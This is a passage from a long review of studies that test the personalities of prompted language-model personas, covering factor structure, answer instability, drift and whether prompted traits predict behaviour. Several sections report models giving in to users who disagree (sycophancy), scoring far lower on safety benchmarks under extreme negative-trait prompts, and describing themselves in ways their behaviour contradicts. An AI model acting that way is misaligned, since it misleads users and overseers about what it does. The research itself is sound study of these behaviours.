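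None of the three models produced these blocks. GPT-4 came closest, with some separation between ordinary and reverse-keyed items, and the other two had almost none when they answered each item in a new conversation. Agreement bias is one likely cause. If some personas lead a model to agree more than others do, items will group by the direction of their wording rather than by trait. Another cause may be the prompts, which were short lists of facts such as "I love to hike", from the same collection of biographies that Serapio-García and colleagues used. Such facts give little indication of whether someone is anxious or tidy, so the model has to infer most of the personality by association.

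The researchers also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which specifies the expected structure in advance and measures how well the answers fit it. On the comparative fit index, 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is the usual minimum. These are the results when the models answered each item in a new conversation:

| Respondents | Alpha | Fit: each trait as one factor | Fit: each trait as three facets | Fit: all five traits together |
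|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

People also fall short of 0.95 in every column, and their last figure comes from the 50-item IPIP questionnaire instead of the BFI-2. The clearest difference is that dividing each trait into facets, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion, brings the human fit close to acceptable but makes GPT-4's much worse. GPT-4's answers therefore seem to lack the finer structure of the human traits. The exact figures deserve less trust than the overall pattern, because a hundred respondents is a small sample for a 60-item factor analysis and the researchers recorded any failure to answer as a 3.

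### How a test can be reliable and have the wrong structure

The alphas in the table meet the usual standard of 0.70, and GPT-4's is higher than the human one. Sühr and colleagues warn that such figures are easy to mistake for evidence of good measurement. Alpha is calculated for one trait at a time, so it cannot detect a failure that involves several traits.

A model might divide its personas into admirable people, who are sociable, kind, organised, calm and curious, and unpleasant people, who are the reverse. Answers within each trait would be highly consistent, so Cronbach's alpha would be close to 1 for all five traits. But all 60 items would form a single group, so the questionnaire would be measuring one dimension instead of five.

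Response bias can also raise alpha if most of a scale's items are keyed in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks that measure personality and willingness to take risks. When few or no items were reverse-keyed, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. When half the items were reversed, the average correlation between items fell to about zero and alpha became negative. Across all 29 measures, the proportion of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' apparent consistency, compared with −0.41 for people.

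The results of Sühr and colleagues therefore conflict less with the Google DeepMind and Cambridge validation than their conclusions suggest. Both teams used short biographies and tested Llama 2-Chat 70B. But Serapio-García and colleagues relied mainly on alpha and the agreement between two questionnaires, while Sühr and colleagues tested the internal structure of one. A model can do well on alpha and agreement between questionnaires but still do badly on tests of internal structure.

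The main numerical disagreement is that Sühr and colleagues found lower alphas than the earlier study had reported for PaLM. They suggest that PaLM may simulate people better, or that the IPIP-NEO may be more reliable because it is longer. Length could explain the whole difference. The standard formula for a test made $n$ times longer with items of the same quality is

$$\alpha_{\text{new}}=\frac{n\,\alpha}{1+(n-1)\,\alpha}.$$

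The IPIP-NEO has five times as many items per trait as the BFI-2. At that length, GPT-4's alpha would rise from 0.90 to 0.98, the same as the best PaLM model's. GPT-3.5's alpha would rise from 0.70 to 0.92, which is within the range that Serapio-García and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### What structure later studies recovered

The HEXACO model of personality came partly from a 2004 study in which 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025) repeated the study with 310 GPT-4 agents. GPT-4 wrote each agent a biography with two good qualities, one flaw, and an occupation chosen to match the census for England and Wales.

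The adjectives did not group into the six factors found in humans. In a six-factor solution, three factors had alphas above 0.90 and resembled honesty, extraversion and agreeableness, but the other three had negative alphas. The researchers preferred a ten-factor solution, whose alphas averaged 0.73. It split the human trait of emotionality into anxiety, sentimentality and a factor for gendered words such as "womanly" and "gentlemanlike". Two other factors, which they named "Unheroic" and "Unartistic", had no clear human counterpart. Choosing the number of factors by average alpha is debatable. Alpha also falls when a factor contains opposites such as "messy" and "overneat" and the scoring does not reverse one of them, so some of the low values may come from the scoring rather than the agents.

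The structure also depended on which agents were tested. Mercer and colleagues repeated the study with a second set of agents, mostly in professional jobs, and the best solution had eight factors. The honesty factor disappeared, most likely because GPT-4 had given these agents mild flaws such as "bad time management", so hardly any of them were dishonest.

Although the agents' traits did not have the human structure, their scores were fairly consistent from one test to another. When the first population took a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire, the scores correlated with those from the adjectives at 0.77 on average, ignoring sign. The correlation was almost as high (0.75) when Claude 3.7 Sonnet filled in the questionnaire from the same biographies, but only 0.22 with the small Llama 3.2 3B.

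Zhang and Ma had better results with their digital twins. They treated each questionnaire item as a point in a network, linked items whose answers go together and checked whether the points clustered into the five traits. On the 44-item BFI, Gemma 4 31B reproduced the five clusters with all seven kinds of background information, gpt-oss-120b with four, DeepSeek V4-Flash with three and Qwen 3.5 Plus with one. When the strength of an item's tie to its cluster did not match the human data, the tie was often stronger in the twins. On a second questionnaire, the 60-item NEO-FFI, the answers of the 702 human respondents did not form five clean clusters either, so the mismatch with the theory there is not peculiar to the models.

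Neither study used prompts that name traits. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, did, with instructions to play a person whose openness is "high", whose extraversion is "very high" and so on. They compared the resulting loadings with human ones using Tucker's congruence coefficient,

$$\varphi=\frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^{H}\lambda_j^{S}}{\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^{H})^2\,\sum_j(\lambda_j^{S})^2}},$$

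where $\lambda_j^{H}$ and $\lambda_j^{S}$ are the loadings of item $j$ for humans and simulated respondents. It is 1 when the two patterns are the same, and 0.85 is the conventional minimum for a fair similarity. Two random halves of the human sample reached 0.98 or more. With the trait prompts, the model reached 0.46 to 0.50 on items from the IPIP questionnaire and 0.61 to 0.63 on the BFI-2, compared with 0.28 and 0.23 when it had no trait information. The prompts clearly helped, but the result was well short of human structure. The model was Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is tiny by current standards, so a large model might do much better. Its size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same model reached about 0.85 on the IPIP items after training on human answers.

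### Whether a simulator should have to pass a factor test

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, argue that confirmatory factor analysis is the wrong test for simulated personalities. Human populations often fail it when researchers compare countries or languages, so to pass, a simulation would have to resemble people more closely than different groups of people resemble each other. The test checks for a near-perfect match, they say, when researchers need to know whether simulations are becoming more like people. They instead compared how average trait levels change with age in simulated and real populations, using one model, DeepSeek V3.

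They are right that the pass mark is harsh. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes a questionnaire written for language models. Its five factors, which are not the Big Five, were almost identical in two halves of the data, with a congruence of at least 0.957. Yet the strict confirmatory fit was only 0.53, the same as GPT-4's in the table above. A poor fit therefore does not prove that the answers lack a stable structure.

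The argument is weaker against factor analysis in general, because Tucker's coefficient is graded. Milano and Marocco's figures, which range from 0.23 without a persona to 0.98 between groups of people, are the kind of progress measure that Bai and colleagues ask for. Their argument also suits some uses better than others. A developer who wants to know whether this year's simulation is better than last year's can ignore the pass mark. But a social scientist who reports that simulated extraverts are happier than simulated introverts needs the extraversion score to mean what it means in people, which a promising trend does not establish.

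### PERSIST and the effect of small changes

A questionnaire score is also hard to interpret if it changes whenever someone rearranges the questions. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) introduces PERSIST, a framework for measuring such changes. The researchers collected over two million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters, and added two Claude models for the experiments on reasoning. The models answered the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The main measure was the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question over repeated runs, usually 250.

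The researchers mostly set the models to choose their most likely answer every time, so any variation came from changes in the prompt. They found the following effects:

- **Question order.** Shuffling the items was enough to change the answers. Larger models were steadier, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations over 0.3.
- **Paraphrase.** The team used 100 rewordings of each question. Compared with shuffling alone, rewording increased the variation significantly only in the four models above 50 billion parameters.
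- **Reasoning.** Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering varied more between runs, although they were usually more confident in each answer. Tosato and colleagues think that a model produces a different justification each time and then follows it to a different answer. These runs did include random sampling, with and without reasoning.
- **Conversation history.** When the 19 models below 50 billion parameters could see their previous answers, they became much less consistent. The four larger models became more consistent.
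- **Persona.** A Buddhist monk gave steadier answers than the default assistant, and a persona with schizophrenia gave less steady ones. Inconsistency may be part of how a model portrays schizophrenia, so this is weak evidence for the paper's broader claim that "misaligned" personas are unstable.

Tosato and colleagues rewrote the items to suit a chatbot, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The answers varied about as much as they did with the original wording.

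A standard deviation of 0.3 is smaller than the paper's language suggests. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. Averaging over the eight or more items of a BFI trait would reduce it further, unless the items all shift together. Tosato and colleagues compare the models' average scores with human norms but not their variability, so it's unclear whether a person who retook the test would answer more consistently. Large models may also seem steadier than they are, because their scores are more extreme and an answer already at the end of the scale has less room to vary.

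Question order affects answers only when the model can see its earlier answers, so researchers can prevent the effect by asking each item in a new conversation, as Serapio-García and colleagues did. Earlier messages can still affect a chatbot with a personality prompt, because it sees them when it writes each reply.

### Personality across tasks and in long conversations

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, tested whether an assigned persona stays the same across different kinds of task. They used five open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Some personas had a setting for each Big Five trait, for example introverted, antagonistic, conscientious, neurotic and open. Others had an occupation, a political position or a mood (happy or sad). Each persona filled in questionnaires, wrote essays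 and social media posts, answered single questions and took part in a short chat. GPT-4o judged which characteristics each text showed, except for the questionnaires, and its judgements agreed reasonably well with human ones on 100 examples.

The researchers measured consistency with entropy, scaled so that 0 means the same result every time and 1 means an even split. If nine texts out of ten seem extraverted and one seems introverted, the entropy is 0.47. For the Big Five personas, entropy averaged between 0.25 and 0.42 depending on the model, compared with 0 to 0.26 for the happy and sad personas. So personality was fairly consistent, but less so than mood.

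Personas were most consistent in questionnaires, essays and posts, which invite them to describe themselves, and less consistent in answers to ordinary questions, such as what music they like. In the single questions and short chats, characteristics stated in the prompt were not significantly more consistent than those it didn't mention. This is a poor result for anyone who wants a chatbot with a recognisable character, although a question about music gives a persona little chance to show a trait like conscientiousness. Entropy also measures only whether a persona's behaviour stays the same, so a persona that is meant to be antagonistic but is always kind would get a perfect score.

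The chats in that study included only two replies from the persona, too few to show whether it fades over time. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises earlier research on longer exchanges. Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to a copy of itself. Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) had GPT-3.5 agents with different personality profiles talk to each other, and some profiles lasted better than others. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports Li and colleagues' hypothesis that the personality prompt gradually loses influence on the replies because it stays at the beginning while the conversation grows. It also cites Yan and colleagues (2024), who found that models gradually lose track of a user's instructions and return to their default behaviour.

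The subject of a conversation matters as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each type of subject. The researchers tracked how closely each model's internal states resembled those of its default assistant character. These states changed little in conversations about coding or writing, but moved a long way from the default in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The researchers assigned no personas, so the experiment doesn't show that a simulated anxious pupil would drift in the same way, but it suggests that an eight-round test on a neutral subject could miss this drift.

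### Social desirability

People often give answers that make them look good. Reusens and colleagues cite Salecha and colleagues (2024), who found that language models also shift their Big Five answers towards the admirable end when they infer that someone is testing their personality.

Social desirability bias is a different problem from agreement bias, and reverse-keyed items do not reveal it. A model that favours answers that sound kind agrees with "I sympathise with others" and disagrees with "I insult people". After reverse-scoring, both answers count as high agreeableness, so the agreement bias is zero and the result looks just like a real trait. Meyer and colleagues make the same point when they explain why social desirability can't account for the bias they measured.

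The main effect on prompted personalities is that unpleasant characters are harder to produce. Reusens and colleagues found that models had trouble remaining antagonistic or careless in essays and chats as well as on questionnaires, although they played sad and neurotic personas well. In Mercer and colleagues' study, all 310 agents gave the same answer to "homicidal", "sadistic" and five other adjectives. The mostly professional agents gave identical answers to 44 adjectives, including "dishonest" and "unethical". No real population is so free of bad character, and a factor analysis cannot detect a trait that doesn't vary. Some agents also accepted both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable", explaining the first as openness to new ideas and the second as firmness.

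Desirability can also make a test look more valid than it is. Milano and Marocco checked whether their trained model reproduced the known links between the Big Five and grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. The model's pattern of correlations matched the published human pattern at 0.87 on average. They then tried a rule that used no information from the model and only treated neuroticism as bad and the other four traits as good, and it scored 0.82.

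## Whether a prompted trait changes what the model does

Milano and Marocco compared questionnaire scores with other questionnaire scores, as most validation studies do. Serapio-García and colleagues also collected status updates, but their prompts told the model to show its character. People who use personas usually want the trait to affect what the model does in conversations where nobody has mentioned personality. For example, they want an agreeable customer to be easier to persuade and a disciplined investor to gamble less.

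### Five behavioural tasks

*The Personality Illusion*, a preprint from September 2025, reports a test of this kind on 12 instruction-tuned models, six small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and six large, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. Each model answered the BFI and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which measures self-control and the pursuit of goals. Each also did five tasks adapted from psychology experiments. Earlier research on people suggests how the traits should relate to behaviour in each task.

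| Tendency | What the model does | A link expected from research on people |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, and a bad card costs points and ends the game. | Extraverts take more risks |
| Social bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two groups, such as Black and White | Open people stereotype less |
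| Overconfidence | Answers a factual question and rates its confidence from 0 to 10 | Extraverts are more overconfident |
| Inconsistency | Sees its own answer again and gives a second confidence rating | Conscientious people are more consistent |
| Sycophancy | Answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answers again after a user takes the opposite view | Agreeable people give in more |

In the first part of the study, the models had no personality prompt. The researchers ran each model 27 times, varying only the temperature (which controls how random the output is), the random seed and a neutral instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then checked whether trait scores were associated with behavior in the tasks, for example whether a model turned over more cards in runs where it scored higher on extraversion. About 24% of these associations were statistically significant.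 Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, which is about what chance would give.

Larger models did somewhat better. When the researchers counted every association, significant or not, 64% went in the same direction as in humans for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3's figure was clearly above chance, and with twelve models, one such result could be luck.

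These figures are weak evidence about personality prompts, because all 27 runs came from the model's default character. It is a bit like testing whether sociable people take more risks by interviewing the same man 27 times, when his sociability would probably vary too little between interviews to predict anything.

### What an agreeable persona changed

The second part of the study did use personality prompts. The prompt for an agreeable persona was a single sentence with three adjectives, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." The prompt for a self-regulation persona used words like "disciplined", "persistent" and "goal-oriented". The researchers tried three sentence patterns, each with three sets of adjectives. They measured sycophancy for the agreeable persona and risk-taking for the self-regulation persona.

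Their analysis works backwards, by using a run's score to predict whether the run had the persona or a default prompt:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{persona})}{1-P(\text{persona})}=\beta_0+\beta x+\text{controls}$$

Here $x$ is the score in standard deviations, and the controls include the model and the temperature. If the persona has no effect on a score, β is close to zero because the score doesn't help predict the persona. For self-reported agreeableness, β was 3.95, so a run that scored one standard deviation higher had about $e^{3.95}\approx 52$ times the odds of having been given the agreeable persona. For sycophancy, β was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03.

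The sycophancy result depended a little on the sentence pattern (β from −0.05 to 0.32). The strongest effect was statistically significant but small, at about 1.4 times the odds. The disciplined persona raised self-reported self-regulation (β between 2.2 and 2.9) but had no reliable effect on risk-taking. It raised self-reported conscientiousness even more than self-regulation, and it lowered agreeableness and openness, which the prompt had not mentioned.

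### Weak prompts, awkward tasks and broad traits

A prompt of three adjectives is a weak way to induce a personality. Serapio-García and colleagues used longer lists, with "extremely" before every word, and other researchers have proposed much longer descriptions as a remedy. The personas also pushed the models toward traits they already tended to show. *The Personality Illusion* reports that instruction-tuned models describe themselves as more agreeable than base models do, so an agreeable persona may require little that a chatbot doesn't already do by default. The researchers did not test a hostile or impulsive persona.

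Sycophancy may also be a poor test of agreeableness. Some of the evidence linking the two in people comes from job interviews, where candidates have something to gain by flattering the interviewer. In the task, a user disagrees with the model about a moral dilemma and the model can answer only yes or no. A compassionate character might well stick to the answer it considers kinder. In the first part of the study, more agreeable self-reports went with more sycophancy among large models, as in people, but with less among small ones. Both results were significant, and they nearly cancelled out in the overall figure.

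The card game has a different weakness. Its instructions give the number of good and bad cards, the value of each, and the goal of maximising points. A model that works out the best number of cards to turn over would therefore choose it whatever its persona. The researchers chose sycophancy and risk-taking for the persona experiment because these tasks had produced the most counterintuitive results in the first part. They may be the tasks on which a personality prompt was least likely to work.

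A more general objection is that Big Five traits predict any single act poorly, because a trait describes how someone tends to behave across many situations. In people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20, so the trait usually explains at most about 4% of the variation in that behaviour. With only 27 runs, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be statistically significant, so the study would usually miss a correlation as weak as those found in people.

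This objection explains the shortage of significant results better than it explains how often the correlations had the right sign. If the true correlation were 0.20, even 27 runs would give the right sign roughly 84% of the time, but the correlations for individual traits had the right sign between 45% and 62% of the time. The expected share would be lower than 84%, though, if a model's scores hardly varied between runs.

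### Asking about a specific intention

Several of the same researchers later tested the objection about broad traits. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory in which people's intentions depend on their attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. These questions name the act and its setting. A Big Five item might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, while the corresponding question asks whether it intends "to flip cards carefully" in a particular card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

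The study tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, on similar tasks: the card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. At first the models again had no personality prompt. Each model did about 54 runs per task. In the most favourable condition, it answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation.

Under those conditions, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. The correlation averaged 0.40 across the card game, sycophancy and honesty. The best Big Five trait for each task reached only 0.06 or 0.07. The researchers also calculated 88 correlations, each between one Big Five trait and one task within a single model. Three were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the about four expected by chance, and two of those three had the wrong sign.

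The objection was therefore partly right, since much of the gap in the earlier study came from asking about broad traits. But the Big Five did worse here than the modest 0.20 sometimes found in people, so the general weakness of broad traits may not fully explain the gap.

Implicit bias showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of −0.59. Models that declared a stronger intention to sort the words without bias then produced more stereotyped pairings. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a mismatch, because this type of test is meant to detect associations that people do not deliberately control. They suggest that safety training has changed what models say about bias more than it has changed the underlying associations.

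### Stable tendencies and priming

Suppose a model is asked about its intentions and agrees that it intends to keep its own judgement. In a later task, it sticks to its answer when a user disagrees. A stable tendency might have produced both the stated intention and the behaviour. Or the earlier questions and responses might have influenced the behaviour because they were still in the conversation when the task began, an effect psychologists call priming.

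Kocielnik and colleagues separated the two explanations by putting the questions and the task in different conversations, with the same model settings. A stable tendency should still produce a correlation, but priming cannot, since the model no longer sees the questions when it does the task. They then repeated the separate-conversation test with personas. These are the correlations:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
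|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | no clear change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

Most of the correlation for honesty remained after the separation, while the one for sycophancy disappeared. The models' stated intentions about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two conditions, with a correlation of 0.59, but answering the questionnaire first changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Several models, including Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, hardly ever gave in to the user when the questions came first, but gave in 75% to 100% of the time in a fresh conversation.

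Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a positive overall correlation across the tasks. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, which had the best result in *The Personality Illusion*, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Qwen3 235B's behaviour also suggests another reason agreeable personas had so little effect on sycophancy in the earlier study. If a model already gives in nearly every time, an agreeable persona cannot make it give in much more.

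For the persona condition, Kocielnik and colleagues took 30 character descriptions from PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic personas. A character might give a model a steadier identity, so that its self-reports in one conversation predict its behavior in another. The characters made self-reports more stable in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But none of the nine models that had lost their correlation recovered it, and the correlation for honesty weakened. The researchers chose the characters for variety of background and personality, not for their willingness to defer to others, so a test with deliberately stubborn and deferential characters could turn out differently.

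Priming is not necessarily a problem for chatbot designers, because a personality prompt stays in the conversation and can influence every reply without giving the model any lasting tendency. But general trait words seem to prime specific acts weakly. The sycophancy results suggest that a designer who wants a character to stand its ground should write that in the prompt instead of relying on the word "disagreeable" to produce it. Priming is a bigger problem for a researcher who wants to predict behaviour from a questionnaire, because testing the behaviour in the same conversation will make the prediction look better than it is.

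### Questionnaires and ordinary replies

Chatbots mostly answer people's questions rather than play card games or resolve yes-or-no dilemmas. Song and colleagues studied question answering in the eight open models that they also tested with disguised questionnaire items. They used 104 real questions from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking. A reply counts as agreeable if people with higher agreeableness scores tended to identify with it.

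Song and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to these replies. For each question with at least one reply linked to a trait, they averaged the log probabilities of the linked replies. The model's score for the trait is the mean of these averages across those questions, so a question with several linked replies counts no more than a question with one. A model inclined to answer agreeably should have a relatively high score for agreeableness.

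The researchers then ranked the five traits by this score and compared the ranking with the one from the model's questionnaire answers. The full BFI and a ten-item version of it agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The ranking from the replies had an average correlation of only 0.26 with the full BFI and 0.11 with the short version. Because there are only five traits to rank, the figures for individual models are erratic, ranging from −0.50 to 0.90 for the full BFI. In people, questionnaire scores did predict which replies new participants identified with, so the choice of replies can't easily explain the models' low correlations.

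Song and colleagues also gave seven of the models demographic personas, such as a right-wing person or someone aged 80 or over. They compared the resulting changes with real group differences in the European Social Survey, which measures values such as tradition and security rather than the Big Five. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes run in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity to people was 0.60 on a 40-item values questionnaire but −0.03 in the replies. A persona aged 20 to 39 scored 0.95 on the questionnaire and −0.26 in the replies.

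The personas changed which replies were probable, but the changes did not match the differences between real groups. The models only assigned probabilities to existing replies, so the test could miss a persona's effect on replies the model writes itself, which might resemble none of the five options.

All of these results use traits and values that psychologists defined for people, which may be the wrong categories for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests this possibility. It measures five traits (responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity) with items about chatbot habits such as unnecessary refusals and disclaimers. The 25 models had no personas. Each wrote five replies to each of 20 ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the same five traits.

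The average correlation between a model's self-report and its human ratings was 0.09. For guardedness it was −0.14, even though human ratings were most reliable for that trait. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored slightly below the average model on self-reported guardedness but far above it in the human ratings. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models, that figure is too uncertain to rule out zero. Models with higher self-reported verbosity also did not write noticeably longer replies.

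The results also depended on who rated the replies. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated them in addition to people. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated with the judge models' ratings at 0.53 but with people's ratings at only 0.18. A researcher who used only judge models would have concluded that the questionnaire worked for this trait.

The findings also limit the use of self-reports to choose between models, which Kocielnik and colleagues still recommend. In their data, models that reported more of a tendency also tended to show more of it. This may hold for questions about a specific act, but across the 25 models, answers to questions about general habits hardly predicted how people rated the replies.

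### Extreme prompts and benchmark scores

Stronger prompts can have large effects outside questionnaires. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) used the trait adjectives from the Google DeepMind and Cambridge study at their highest intensity. Their prompt for low conscientiousness lists ten adjectives, beginning "I'm extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy". They tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions; and ETHICS, a test of moral judgement.

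Prompting for low conscientiousness had the largest effect. It lowered scores on the safety benchmarks by 20 to 40 percentage points and substantially reduced MMLU scores. High extraversion hardly changed general knowledge but made the models less truthful. TruthfulQA scores fell by 4.6 points for GPT-4.1, 6.8 for Llama 4 Maverick and 9.4 for Llama 3. High neuroticism lowered Llama 3 70B's score on everyday moral questions by 10.5 points.

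These results show that personality prompts change more than what a model says about itself. They also help to explain why *The Personality Illusion* found so little effect. Fitz and colleagues used ten intensified adjectives, while the earlier study used three plain ones. The direction of the change also seems to matter. *Raising* conscientiousness improved one part of the ETHICS benchmark by only 3.5 points for GPT-4.1 and 6.9 for Llama 3 70B. A chatbot trained to be careful and polite has more room to get worse than to get better, and *The Personality Illusion* tested only personas with desirable traits.

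It is less clear that the prompts induced anything like a human trait. The models had to respond "in a way that matches this description", and giving wrong answers is an easy way to portray someone extremely careless, even though a real person who is messy and lazy still knows many of the answers. Similarly, a model playing an immoral character might choose the wrong option on an ethics test while being able to identify the right one. This change in behaviour matters for safety, but it may be closer to playing a role as instructed than to having a disposition.

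When Fitz and colleagues prompted for low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism together, scores on everyday moral questions fell by 26.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 22.0 for Llama 3 70B, but their MMLU scores fell by less than 3 points. The small MMLU drop is puzzling because, if low conscientiousness makes a model careless with facts, a combined prompt that includes it should too. Fitz and colleagues take this as evidence that personality can affect safety independently of ability, but the effects could also depend on the exact mix of adjectives. The researchers tested only one wording of the prompt and acknowledge that small changes to it could produce large differences in performance.

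### Personality in a dispute

A benchmark can show that a prompt changes a model's behaviour, but researchers need data from people in the same situation to tell whether people with the trait behave the same way. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used 248 role-played disputes between people who had also completed a Big Five questionnaire. In each dispute, a buyer who ordered a sports jersey online for a sick nephew negotiates with the seller over a refund, the removal of negative reviews and an apology.

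The researchers then had pairs of AI agents conduct the same dispute. They ran 500 simulations with GPT-4o mini and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent received a mix of traits drawn from the range found in people, expressed as 15 adjectives with qualifiers such as "very" and "a bit". This description is much milder than the one Fitz and colleagues used, and it covers all five traits at once.

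GPT-4o classified what the speakers said. Competitive moves include threats and appeals to rules or fairness, while cooperative moves include proposals, concessions and statements of what someone needs. To escalate is to answer a non-competitive move with a competitive one. Kwon and colleagues then used regression to find out which of a speaker's traits predicted each outcome. These are some of the significant results:

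| Outcome | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the final deal to the speaker | No trait mattered | Agreeable agents did worse in all three models |
| Accepting an offer | Neurotic people were less likely to accept | Introverted Claude agents were more likely to accept |
| Share of competitive moves | Extraverts made more | Extraverted GPT-4o mini and Gemini agents made more |
| Returning a cooperative move | Open people did so more often | Agreeable GPT-4o mini and Gemini agents did so more often |
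| Escalating | No trait mattered | Agreeable GPT-4o mini and Claude agents did so less often |

The prompts clearly changed how the agents negotiated. The effect of extraversion on competitive moves matched the human result, but most of the other effects did not. Agents prompted to be agreeable gave way, returned cooperation and avoided fights, as the word "agreeable" suggests. But someone who practised negotiating with these agents would learn that agreeable opponents settle for worse deals, a pattern that Kwon and colleagues did not find in people.

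Part of that pattern may come from the design. The researchers made the apology more important to agreeable agents because agreeable people had cared more about it. An agent's final score depends on how much it values what it receives, so this adjustment alone could have linked agreeableness to the score. The comparison with people also relies heavily on which effects were statistically significant. A trait's effect can be significant in the simulations but not in people even when it is about the same size in both, and with 248 human disputes, the study could have missed modest effects. GPT-4o's classifications, which were 81% accurate, added more noise.

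Personality made little difference to the overall mix of moves in either people or agents, and the differences between models were larger. Claude agents rarely escalated, while GPT-4o mini agents escalated readily. People usually set out the facts first and made proposals and concessions later, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini agents rarely spent time on the facts at the start. The choice of model may therefore matter more than the personality adjectives in the prompt for creating a realistic opponent in a training exercise.

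## What people perceive in a prompted personality

People who use a tutoring bot or a simulated customer encounter its personality only through conversation. Human ratings therefore test whether a prompted trait is noticeable to the person it is meant for, which questionnaires and card games do not. Psychologists use a similar method, called an informant report, when they ask someone's friends or colleagues to fill out a personality inventory about that person.

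### 500 chatbots and 500 users

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, built 500 chatbots from GPT-4o and had a different person talk to each one. Each prompt set one Big Five trait high or low and left the other four open. It used five adjectives drawn at random from the Google DeepMind and Cambridge list, each preceded by "extremely", so a prompt for an agreeable chatbot might include "extremely kind, extremely honest, extremely trustful". The prompt also gave the chatbot one of five jobs: interviewing a candidate, helping with a crisis at work, offering emotional support, planning a trip or teaching a topic. Each combination of trait, level and job had ten chatbots, each with its own draw of adjectives.

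The conversations averaged eight or nine turns. Afterwards, the users rated their chatbot on a 15-item version of the BFI-2 and filled in a questionnaire about the experience. The chatbots also answered three inventories under the same personality prompts.

The three inventories agreed closely with one another, at 0.85 or more on average, but much less with the users. The table compares chatbots prompted high on a trait with those prompted low, averaged over the five jobs (the maximum difference is 4).

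| Trait | High–low difference in self-reports | High–low difference in users' ratings | Correlation of self-reports with users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.65 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 3.37 | 2.42 | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.68 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Neuroticism | 3.80 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Openness | 3.56 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Users could easily tell kind chatbots from unkind ones. For the other traits, users perceived a difference of less than a point, although the chatbots' self-reports differed by more than three and a half points. Even the "extremely" neurotic chatbots got an average neuroticism rating of 2.8, on the calm side of the scale. Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may suppress anxious behaviour while doing a job.

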